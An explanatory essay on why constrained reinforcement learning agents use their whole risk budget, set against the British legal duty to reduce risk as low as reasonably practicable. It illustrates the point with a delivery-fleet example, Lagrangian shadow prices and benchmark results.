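# Why constrained reinforcement learning agents use their whole risk budget, and the legal duty to reduce risk further

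## Risk limits in reinforcement learning and in safety law

A risk limit is the most harm an activity may cause on average, for example a number of deaths per year. Reinforcement learning, a way of training software to make decisions, and British safety law both use such limits. In reinforcement learning, the limit is usually treated as a budget, so the software earns as much reward as it can while keeping its risk at or below the limit, and it gets no credit for reducing risk further. British safety law also requires operators to take every further precaution that is reasonably practicable, even when their risk is already below the limit. An operator just under the limit may therefore still be breaking the law, and complying can mean keeping risk well below the limit.

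*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how AI companies could use such limits, describes both readings. Under the simplest kind of threshold, a company may choose any safety measures that bring the risk below the line. Many industries instead use two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and risk between the two must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the same arrangement for sites where a major industrial accident could happen. Under this guidance, a risk in the band below the unacceptable region is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

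ALARP is the duty to keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would require a grossly disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or trouble. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, the presumption is that the duty-holder (the person or organisation legally obliged to control the risk) will adopt a safety measure unless they can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

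The two uses of a limit conflict when an operator uses the legal ceiling as the limit in a learning problem. Training can then raise the agent's risk to a level that the law allows only as a worst case.

### Maximising reward under a cost limit

*Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by Murphy (2024), describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. An agent, the program that makes the decisions, acts on an environment, observes what happens and acts again. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives the action it takes in each situation, or the probabilities of its possible actions. Each action earns a reward, a number that measures how good the action was in that situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

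The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations (states), the available actions, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The score of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

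Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. E is the average over the random outcomes possible while the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives two steps from now counts as 81.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a second number to every step, the cost c(s, a). Cost here means the measured quantity of harm or risk, never money. It might be 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, or it might measure damage directly. The expected discounted cost J_c(π) has the same form as J_r(π), with costs in place of rewards, and the problem is to

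maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. The amount of cost that d allows is the risk budget. Researchers in the field already talk this way: Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write of a "cost budget", and McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limit itself a budget. The word fits the mathematics. Cost appears only in the constraint, so of two policies that both meet the limit, the one with more reward ranks higher, however much more harm it does. That is the root of a result that Fan and colleagues prove, that the best policy lies exactly on the limit whenever the limit rules out every policy that would be best without it.

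Researchers usually trace the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Altman with introducing the framework and call it the prevalent one in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents under safety constraints. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the problem back further, to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markov decision processes. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, then gave an algorithm for finding the best policy under constraints on how often the process visits each state and takes each action.

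A CMDP of this kind limits the average cost, so a policy can satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d and still have a very bad year. Designers who want something stricter can use other constraints. McMahan discusses chance constraints, which cap the probability of a bad outcome such as going over budget, and almost-sure constraints, which require the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe limits that hold at every instant, such as the maximum torque of a robot arm, where a single breach can irreversibly damage the hardware. For rare deaths, though, it is natural to limit the average, because a rule that no run may ever contain a death would forbid most useful activities. HSE accepts this, telling its staff that nobody can entirely remove the risk of an activity without stopping it.

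### A delivery fleet with five operating modes

This example, with invented numbers, compares the two uses of a limit. A company can run its delivery fleet in five modes, which might differ in speed, hours and routes. Each mode has a yearly benefit, meaning the money left after expenses, and an expected number of deaths per year.

| Mode | Yearly benefit | Expected deaths per year | Average time between deaths |
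| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £1,000k | 0.10 | 10 years |
| B | £940k | 0.05 | 20 years |
| C | £860k | 0.03 | about 33 years |
| D | £660k | 0.01 | 100 years |
| E (stopped) | £0 | 0 | no deaths |

The limit is 0.07 expected deaths per year, or about one death every fourteen years. These figures are totals over everyone the fleet might kill, including drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Regulators often quote the risk to one person instead. HSE, for instance, puts the yearly risk of a fatal accident for a worker in Great Britain at less than one in 100,000. The fleet example gives no figure for individual risk.

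The fleet is a very simple CMDP with a single state. The five modes are the actions, the yearly benefit is the reward, expected deaths are the cost, and the cost limit d is 0.07. Each year is a separate problem, with no discounting.

That last choice is harmless here but easy to get wrong. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) states that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost it applies to, and notes that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted sum over one episode, which is how the fleet's yearly limit works. Suppose the company wanted to plan over an endless future with a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.95. Constant yearly benefits and deaths would then each add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20 times their yearly value, so the matching limit would be 1.4. An engineer who left the limit at 0.07 would in effect allow 0.0035 deaths per year, a twentieth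 of what the company intended.

The company may also mix modes by chance. If it tosses a fair coin each morning to decide between B and C, the yearly benefit averages £900k and the expected deaths come to 0.04, halfway between the two modes. Running B and C on alternate days gives the same averages. Such mixing is standard in the theory. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied a system with finitely many states and a hard limit on its long-run average cost. They showed that if any policy can meet the limit, then there is a best policy that is either a fixed rule with no randomness or a mix of two fixed rules, with a biased coin deciding between them. Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised policies with problems that have several constraints, but Beutler and Ross's result implies that a single limit can require one.

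Allowing randomness also makes the best policy easier to compute. McMahan explains that linear programming finds the best randomised policy under expected-cost limits in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. If the policy must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard even with one constraint, and no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

### The price of each further reduction

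Going from A to B, the company gives up £60k of benefit a year and avoids 0.05 expected deaths a year, which is £1.2m per expected death avoided. The same calculation gives rising figures for the other steps.

| Step | Benefit given up per year | Expected deaths avoided per year | Benefit given up per expected death avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | £60k | 0.05 | £1.2m |
| B to C | £80k | 0.02 | £4m |
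| C to D | £200k | 0.02 | £10m |
| D to E | £660k | 0.01 | £66m |

The first step halves the deaths and costs the company only 6% of the benefit. The last step prevents one expected death per century, but the company has to stop altogether and lose its entire remaining benefit of £660k.

This series describes the trade-off curve, which gives the highest reward attainable at each level of risk. With expected deaths on the horizontal axis and yearly benefit on the vertical axis, the curve starts at E, where both are zero, and runs through D, C and B to A. It is straight between neighbouring modes because mixing two modes in different proportions produces every point on the line that joins them. The last column of the table gives the slope of each line. The curve is steep near zero risk, rising by £66m per expected death between E and D, and nearly flat at the risky end, rising by only £1.2m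 per expected death between B and A.

Mixes of modes that are not neighbours fall below the curve. An even mix of A and C brings in £930k with 0.065 expected deaths. The company could bring in £958k with the same expected deaths by running A on three days in ten and B on the other seven.

All five modes can lie on the trade-off curve only if the price rises from step to step. Suppose that C brought in only £780k. The price per expected death avoided would then be £8m for the step from B to C and £6m for the step from C to D. But an even mix of B and D has the same risk as C, 0.03, and brings in £800k, so C would no longer lie on the curve. More generally, in any CMDP that allows random policies, each further unit of risk avoided along the trade-off curve requires giving up at least as much reward as the unit before it.

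### A money value for the legal test

Comparing these prices with the ALARP duty requires a money value for safety. The value of preventing a fatality, V, is the sum officials use for avoiding one statistical death. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people avoids one such death a year, although nobody can identify the person saved. The example sets V at £2m, whereas HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives £1,336,800 at 2003 prices.

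ALARP is stricter than an even balance, because a measure can be compulsory even when its sacrifice exceeds its benefit. The disproportion factor, κ, is how many times the valued benefit the sacrifice can reach before the disproportion is gross. The example sets κ at 3, which makes the ALARP price, κV, £6m per expected death avoided. A measure that avoids 0.01 expected deaths a year has a valued benefit of £20,000 a year, so a sacrifice of up to £60,000 a year is not yet grossly disproportionate. The benefit that the fleet gives up in a safer mode can be treated as the sacrifice, since the HSE checklist lets a duty-holder count continuing production losses, for instance where a measure slows the work down.

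Both values are illustrative, and κ is much less settled than V. The checklist uses factors from 1 upwards, with larger factors for larger risks, and its worked example of an explosion at a chemical plant treats a factor above 10 as unlikely. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, states in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations determine whether a disproportion is gross, and that ONR has no algorithm for deciding this. It judges case by case, and for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, a figure that comes from evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. With V held at £2m, the ALARP price would be £2m at a factor of 1 and £20m at a factor of 10.

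## Why the best constrained policy uses the whole risk budget

With a limit of 0.07 expected deaths a year, the delivery company earns most by running mode A 40% of the time and mode B 60% of the time. That mix brings in £964k a year and causes exactly 0.07 expected deaths, which uses the whole risk budget. If the limit rules out the policy an agent would follow without it, and the agent may randomise, then whenever it has unused budget it can earn more by shifting slightly towards that policy.

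### Occupancy measures

A policy amounts to the fraction of days the fleet spends in each of its five modes. Benefit and expected deaths are both averages over the modes, weighted by those fractions. Moving a tenth of the days from B to A therefore adds £6k a year and 0.005 expected deaths, whatever the fleet does on the other days.

Problems with many states look messier, because today's action affects which states come next. Occupancy measures make them as simple as the fleet. The occupancy measure of a policy π gives, for each state s and action a, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in s taking a:

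ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes one action at the first step and another at every later step has shares of 0.1 and 0.9. The two scores of a policy then become plain sums over states and actions:

J_r(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

J_c(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

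If the first action in that example has a cost of 5 and the second a cost of 1, the total discounted cost is (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) / 0.1 = 14, which equals 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure because each is a sum of shares multiplied by fixed numbers.

An agent cannot choose the shares freely. A van, for example, cannot spend time on the motorway without first taking the slip road. For each state, the share of time spent there must equal the share from starting there plus the share from arriving there from other states. These balance equations are linear too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Altman's 1999 book with showing that the CMDP therefore becomes a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear score under linear constraints. The shares that satisfy the equations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces,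 and the cost limit makes one more flat cut through it.

The boundary result depends on the polytope being convex. If two policies have occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂, every weighted average of ρ₁ and ρ₂ is also the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the two original policies' rewards and costs.

The simplest way to get such an average is to toss a coin once, at the start, and follow the chosen policy throughout. Tossing a coin at every step can give a different average. Suppose an accident needs two careless steps in a row, and one policy is always careless while the other never is. In a two-step run, a single fair toss at the start gives a 1/2 chance of an accident, but a fresh toss before each step gives only 1/4. To match the single toss without remembering it, the agent can toss at the first step and then repeat its first action.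 Beutler and Ross, who studied long-run averages, warn against assuming that tossing at every step averages the long-run frequencies of the two policies. They instead argue that the average cost moves continuously from below the limit to above it as the coin's bias changes, so some bias meets the limit exactly.

### The boundary theorem

Fan and colleagues state the theorem for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Suppose that at least one policy meets the limit, and that every policy that would be optimal without the limit exceeds it. Then every optimal policy π* within the limit has J_c(π*) = d.

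Suppose, for contradiction, that some best constrained policy π* has J_c(π*) < d. We will find a better constrained policy. Let π_r be any policy that is best without the limit, so that J_c(π_r) > d.

1. The policy π_r earns strictly more than π*. If the two earned the same, π* would itself be best without the limit, and the theorem assumes that no such policy meets the limit.
2. Take a weight w between 0 and 1. By convexity, some policy π_w has the occupancy measure (1 − w)ρ* + wρ_r, where ρ* and ρ_r belong to π* and π_r.
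3. By linearity, J_r(π_w) = (1 − w) J_r(π*) + w J_r(π_r). This is more than J_r(π*) for every w above zero.
4. Also by linearity, J_c(π_w) = (1 − w) J_c(π*) + w J_c(π_r). This stays at or below d as long as w is at most (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)), which is a positive number because π* has budget to spare.

So π_w meets the limit and earns more than π*, which contradicts the claim that π* was best.

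In the fleet, π_r is mode A. Suppose someone proposes B, at 0.05 expected deaths, as the best policy. The largest permitted weight on A is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.4, and the resulting mix earns 0.6 × £940k + 0.4 × £1,000k = £964k. If we start from C instead, the same formula gives a weight of 4/7 on A, and the mix earns £940k. This is more than C's £860k but less than £964k, although both mixes use the whole budget of 0.07. A policy can therefore use the whole budget without being the best one that does, and proving that no permitted policy earns more than £964k requires a different method.

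### The shadow price of the limit

That tool is the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit by a charge λ ≥ 0 on each unit of risk:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − d )

For any fixed λ ≥ 0, maximizing the Lagrangian is an ordinary decision problem without a constraint, with r − λc as its reward. A policy within the limit has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian score is at least its true reward. The highest Lagrangian score over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the true reward of any policy within the limit. Different values of λ give different bounds for the fleet.

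| Charge λ per expected death | Best mode at that charge | Upper bound on yearly benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £0 | A | £1,000k |
| £1m | A | £970k |
| £1.2m | A and B tie | £964k |
| £2m | B | £980k |
| £4m | B and C tie | £1,020k |

The lowest bound is £964k, and the mix of A and B reaches it, so no policy within the limit does better. The charge that gives this bound is called λ*, and here it is £1.2m per expected death.

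Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the bound and the attainable benefit meet in constrained reinforcement learning generally, including problems with continuous states and actions. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. They prove it by mixing occupancy measures to show that the trade-off curve, which gives the best attainable reward for each limit, never bends upwards.

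At the optimum, the charge and the unused budget satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

λ* ( J_c(π*) − d ) = 0

The product of the charge and the unused budget is zero, so at least one of them must be zero. If the charge is positive, the best policy must therefore be exactly on the limit.

Economists call λ* the shadow price of the constraint. It is the slope of the trade-off curve at the limit, or the extra reward per unit of extra permitted risk. If the company could raise its limit from 0.07 to 0.08, it would run A more often and earn £12k more a year (£1.2m × 0.01). This rate applies only to small changes, and it depends on where the limit is set.

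| Limit (expected deaths per year) | Best policy | Yearly benefit | Expected deaths per year | Shadow price per expected death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | A | £1,000k | 0.10 | £0 |
| 0.07 | 40% A, 60% B | £964k | 0.07 | £1.2m |
| 0.04 | 50% B, 50% C | £900k | 0.04 | £4m |
| 0.02 | 50% C, 50% D | £760k | 0.02 | £10m |
| 0.005 | 50% D, 50% E | £330k | 0.005 | £66m |

The curve has a corner at a limit of exactly 0.05, so the price of risk depends on which way the limit moves. Loosening it gains £1.2m per extra expected death, while tightening it gives up £4m per expected death avoided.

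*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works out a case with 18 states. A factory sells each unit it makes for 10. With dirty energy a unit takes 2 in expenses and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, and with clean energy it takes 5 and emits half a ton. The factory may emit 31.35 discounted tons, 30% of what it would emit if it simply maximised profit. The exact solution of the linear program emits 31.35 tons, the whole allowance, and earns 186.4 where the unlimited factory would earn 273.0. The shadow price is 1.20 per ton, and the two energy sources explain it: switching a unit from clean to dirty energy saves 3 in expenses and adds 2.5 tons, and 3 / 2.5 = 1.20. (That the fleet also arrives at 1.2 is a coincidence.)

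The best policy for the factory chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in just one state. Beutler and Ross report, in a note added in proof, that when there is a single limit, some best policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and follows a fixed rule everywhere else.

### No credit for risk below the limit

Mode B alone earns £24k a year less than the best mix but leads to 0.02 fewer expected deaths a year, or one fewer every fifty years. A company director might well prefer B, but the CMDP ranks the mix higher because it earns more.

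An agent that uses the whole budget is therefore correctly optimising the problem as the designers wrote it. It can do so without any intention to cause harm or any fault in its training. A linear-programming solver, which learns nothing, gets the same answer from the table of modes. In practice the limit works as a target. In the table of limits above, each time the company tightens the limit below 0.10, the fleet's risk falls to the new limit and no further. Fan and colleagues also read the theorem as a reason to approach the limit, and they build a training method that raises an agent's risk when it is below the limit.

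The Lagrangian charges for every unit of risk, including units below the limit, but the best policy still uses the whole budget because λ* is set at the charge that makes the whole budget worth using. λ* therefore changes with the limit, rising to £4m if the company tightens the limit to 0.04 and falling to zero if the company loosens it to 0.12. The fleet's λ* of £1.2m reflects what A and B earn, not the £2m value of preventing a fatality, and it is far below the fleet's ALARP price of £6m. At £1.2m per expected death, A, B and every mix of the two have the same score after the charge, £880k, so the charge does not favour B over the mix. Of all these, only the 40:60 mix uses the budget exactly, and it earns the most among those within the limit.

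### When the best policy stays below the limit

The theorem does not hold when its assumptions fail, and the simplest example is a limit too loose to affect the best policy. If the company may cause 0.12 expected deaths a year, it runs mode A all the time, causes 0.10 and leaves 0.02 unused, because no mode earns more than A at any level of risk.

A tie for the highest earnings can also leave some of the budget unused, but it doesn't have to. Suppose engineers find a sixth mode that earns the same £1,000k as A with only 0.06 expected deaths. Under the limit of 0.07, always using the new mode is a best policy. So is using the new mode 75% of the time and A 25% of the time, which earns the same amount but causes 0.07 expected deaths. The CMDP ranks these two policies equally, so a solver may return the mix even though its extra 0.01 expected deaths bring no extra earnings.

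A ban on randomising has a larger effect. If the company must pick one mode and keep to it, the best choice within the limit is B, at 0.05 expected deaths, which lowers the yearly benefit by £24k. The ban would also have to cover fixed timetables, since running A on two days in every five gives the same 40:60 mix. Larger problems also tend to leave less of the budget unused. In the factory example, 18 states with 8 actions each allow 8¹⁸ fixed rules, about 18 quadrillion, and it would be surprising if none of those within the allowance came close to using it all.

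A limit of zero is a special case because expected deaths cannot be negative. Every policy that meets the limit is then exactly on it, so the theorem's conclusion holds trivially and risk cannot be reduced further. The fleet has to stop to meet this limit. A charge of £66m or more per expected death also stops the fleet, because at £66m the charges equal the whole benefit of mode D.

In other problems, no finite charge is high enough to make the agent meet the limit. Beutler and Ross found that the Lagrangian method sometimes breaks down when the limit equals the lowest average cost that any policy can reach. This can happen if the agent has infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent can choose any level of risk x from 0 to 1 and receives a reward of √x. Under a charge λ of 1 or more, its score √x − λx is highest at x = 1/(4λ²), which is never zero. Near zero, a small increase in risk adds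 so much reward that some risk is worth taking under any finite charge, even though a limit of zero forbids it.

The remaining exception arises when the software can represent only some policies. Suppose the fleet's scheduling program can divide the year only into quarters. The best schedule within the limit is then one quarter of A and three quarters of B, with 0.0625 expected deaths and a benefit of £955k. Another schedule, half A, a quarter B and a quarter C, causes exactly 0.07 expected deaths but earns only £950k. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for a restricted class of policies if that class can earn as much as the best constrained policy overall, which quarterly schedules within the limit cannot do.

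Neural networks are much less restricted. Paternain and colleagues consider policy classes that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state. They show that the occupancy measures then differ by at most ε / (1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.001 in the action probabilities can grow to 0.1, so longer horizons require a closer match. But a network that matches closely enough can make the loss of reward as small as one likes.

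Training may not find the best policy even if the agent can represent it. Training usually changes the policy in small steps. Fan and colleagues prove that a small step can use spare budget to gain reward, but their proof covers only cases where the changes that raise reward fastest also tend to raise cost. In other cases, the agent can settle on a policy whose cost is below the limit.

### Limits on the probability of harm and on the worst cases

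Chance constraints cap a probability instead of the average amount of harm. The joint form, described in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any time during a run.

The boundary result also holds when the limit is on the probability of harm, because that probability is the expected value of a number that is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. If one policy crashes in 1% of runs and another in 20%, choosing between them with a fair coin at the start gives a 10.5% chance of a crash. The mixing proof therefore still works, provided that the agent may randomise in this way. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) relies on the same kind of mixing. It treats every randomised policy as equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones, and searches over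 those choices.

*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) finds a counterpart to the fleet's A and B. It minimizes a control objective while keeping the system safe with probability at least α. Under the optimal penalty for lost safety, several policies may tie on the objective plus the penalty. If the tied policy with the lowest objective is safe enough, it is optimal. Otherwise, a mix of two tied policies whose safety probability is exactly α is optimal. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, impose a stricter rule, under which the safety probability must hold over the next stretch of steps from every safe state the agent reaches. They also find an optimal policy that chooses randomly between two actions, with the actions and their probabilities depending on the state.

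When the constraint is a limit on the probability of harm, a policy can even score better by causing that harm. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, point out that the usual method minimises an objective, such as battery use, averaged over all runs, safe and unsafe. A crashed quadcopter stops using battery, so crashing lowers the average, and the resulting policies "invite constraint violations". They propose counting the objective only over safe runs, and turn this problem into a CMDP by adding information to the state. This removes the reward for crashing but does not by itself reward a crash probability below the permitted one.

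The survey of constraint formulations notes that most work does not handle the joint constraint directly, and that one common substitute adds up the probabilities of being in an unsafe state at each step. This sum overstates the chance of ever being in one. For example, an agent that enters an unsafe zone in 2% of runs and stays for five steps each time contributes 10% to the sum. A policy that uses up the substitute limit may therefore be well within the real one, but only because the designers measured the risk crudely.

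The mixing proof fails for constraints that must hold with certainty. If the total cost may never exceed a budget, giving even a small weight to a policy that sometimes exceeds it breaks the rule. For example, a van with a range of 100 km and round trips of 30 km can make only three trips, which leaves 10 km unused. McMahan notes that every type of constraint other than a limit on the expected value, including a limit on the chance of exceeding a total budget, remains hard to compute with even when the agent may randomise. The best policy under a chance limit is therefore hard to find, but the mixing argument still shows that it lies at the limit.

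Tail-risk measures depend only on the worst outcomes. The most common one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), applied to harm, is the average harm in the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10% of years. When a policy chooses at random between two others, its CVaR is not generally the weighted average of theirs. For example, suppose one policy never causes harm and another causes 10 units of harm in half of all years. Their CVaRs at 10% are 0 and 10. A policy that follows the second with probability 0.1 and the first otherwise causes 10 units of harm in 5% of years. Those years make up half of the worst 10%, and the other half have no harm, so its CVaR is 5, whereas the weighted average is 1.

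Even so, the boundary result holds if harm is bounded and the coin toss counts as part of the uncertainty. The mixing proof needs only that adding a little of the higher-reward policy raises the reward, and that it raises the measured risk without a jump. CVaR doesn't jump under these conditions, so a policy with some of its CVaR limit unused can still add a small amount of the riskier policy and earn more reward. The amount it can add is smaller than under a limit on average harm. In the example, a CVaR limit of 5 permits a weight of 0.1 on the harmful policy, while a limit of 5 on average harm permits a weight of 1.

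## How close trained agents come to their limits

The best constrained policy uses the whole risk budget, but training does not always find the best policy. The training program can only estimate the agent's true expected cost from a batch of trial runs, adjust the policy slightly and repeat. The finished agent may be below, at or above its limit.

One widely used family, the Lagrangian methods, searches for the shadow price by trial and error. After each batch, the program changes the charge λ on each unit of cost:

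new λ = max(0, λ + k × (estimated cost − d))

Here k is a small positive number. The charge rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls while the agent is below it. A lower charge makes risky actions more attractive, so these methods pull the agent towards the limit from both sides until the charge reaches zero.

Suppose the delivery company updates its charge in this way every year and runs whichever mode is best at that charge. When the charge is below £1.2m per expected death, the company runs A, which exceeds the limit by 0.03, so the charge rises. When the charge is above £1.2m, the company runs B, which is 0.02 under the limit, so the charge falls. The rises and falls balance when the fleet spends two years in A for every three in B. Averaged over the years, this matches the best mix, which is 40:60, but the fleet never runs that mix in any single year. If the company stops adjusting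 the charge and stays in its current mode, that mode is either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which leaves some of the budget unused.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the same problem in neural networks. The penalty adjusts late, so agents behave unsafely while it is small and too cautiously once it has grown.

### An update that raises cost

The training method of Fan and colleagues aims at the limit directly. It uses two gradients, which are the directions of change in the policy's parameters that raise reward (g_r) and cost (g_c) fastest. Each update has two parts:

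update = [ g_r − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c ] − η (J_c − d) g_c / ‖g_c‖

The term in square brackets is the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed. For small steps, it raises reward and leaves cost almost unchanged. The second term, whose strength η the designer chooses, moves the cost towards the limit d. It lowers the cost if the agent is over the limit, but if the agent is below the limit, J_c − d is negative and the term raises the cost, more strongly the more budget is left.

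The update is equivalent to a Lagrangian step with the charge

λ = g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖² + η (J_c − d) / ‖g_c‖

For example, if g_r·g_c is 2, g_c has length 1 and η is 0.1, the charge is 2 when the agent is at the limit, 1 when it is 10 units below the limit, and −1 when it is 30 units below. A negative charge rewards the agent for causing harm. Ordinary Lagrangian methods never do this, because their charge cannot fall below zero.

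Below the limit, the second part of the update raises the cost even when this gains no reward. Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit d, assuming exact gradients and a cost gradient that never vanishes. They do not assume that the limit restricts reward, so the method can drive the agent's risk up to the limit even if a designer has set it needlessly loose.

The paper also introduces a score called boundary proximity, the absolute difference between measured cost and the limit, with smaller values meaning fuller use of the budget. The score counts unused budget as a defect equal to an overrun of the same size. With a limit of 25, agents with costs of 20 and 30 both score 5. Fan and colleagues warn that the score is not a general substitute for measuring reward.

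They tested the method on one task, SafetyPointGoal1, in which a simulated robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost in unsafe areas. They compared it with two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO. CRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost depending on whether the agent meets the limit, and ESPO adjusts each step according to how the reward and cost gradients interact. The new method earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the cost of both baselines stayed well below it. One task cannot establish a general ranking, and the paper does not claim one. The trained version also relies on a rough estimate of the remaining budget that the paper's proof does not cover.

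### Benchmarks that reward closeness to the limit

Ma, Ji and Gao were already treating unused budget as a shortcoming in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024). Their algorithm starts training with a loose budget, then alternates between maximising reward within the current budget and minimising cost without giving up that reward. If training settles far below the intended budget, the algorithm enlarges the current budget and continues.

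They set the intended budget at 25 and judged a result better the higher its reward and the closer its cost to 25. Their results table prints the closest cost in bold. On CarGoal1, a driving task, the bold figure is their own method's 26.90, which is over budget. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, stayed within budget at 21.02, but its cost was further from 25 and it earned less reward (20.68 against 26.50).

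Ma and colleagues also ran CRPO on PointGoal1, where its cost was 29.92. When Fan's group tested CRPO on a task of the same name, it stayed well inside the limit. How close an agent comes to its limit may therefore depend as much on the experimental settings as on the algorithm.

Belouadah and colleagues use a stricter convention, counting any result above the limit as poor performance and then preferring the highest reward among the rest, as a CMDP does. They compared twelve methods on nine simulated tasks, all with a limit of 25. The table gives the average costs for PPO-Lagrangian, their own method CSPO (which adds a correction whenever the agent exceeds the limit), and EPO (which uses an adaptive penalty).

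| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO | EPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 24.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian finished within 3 units of the limit on eight of the nine tasks. It was below the limit on five tasks and above it on four. On the first five tasks, which reward a robot for moving forward and penalise excessive speed, CSPO and EPO often left much of the budget unused. On the last four, in which a robot must reach targets while avoiding unsafe areas, all three methods ended close to 25.

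That unused budget did not always mean lost reward. On Hopper, CSPO earned a reward of 1,692 with a cost of 7.1, while another method, C-TRPO, earned 1,597 with a cost of 23.2. C-TRPO's cost was more than three times as high, but the difference in reward is within the margin of error. This can happen because trained policies usually fall short of the trade-off curve, so an agent may be able to become safer without giving up any reward.

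The choice of limits also affects how often agents reach them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that experimenters typically set a separate limit for each task so that it is neither too loose nor too tight. When the paper applied a limit of 20 to six tasks, rewards on two of them fell to near zero for every method, but PPO-Lagrangian still finished close to the limit on all six, between 18.5 and 20.8. *CRAX* (2026), a newer set of test environments, lets researchers adjust the limit to make a task easier or harder. Most benchmark limits therefore restrict reward, and the boundary theorem predicts that agents will use the full budget when limits do so.

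Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that treating a limit as a budget suits quantities such as fuel or total exposure, but not joint torque or ground impact in a simulated walking body. Exceeding either of those limits means that the gait is getting worse, and walking gently for a while does not justify a harder impact later. After each violation, their method reduces the reward the agent can still collect.

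### Average limits in language models

Developers have applied the same mathematics to chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model is trained to score higher. A variant called Safe RLHF learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes this variant as maximising the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit, usually zero.

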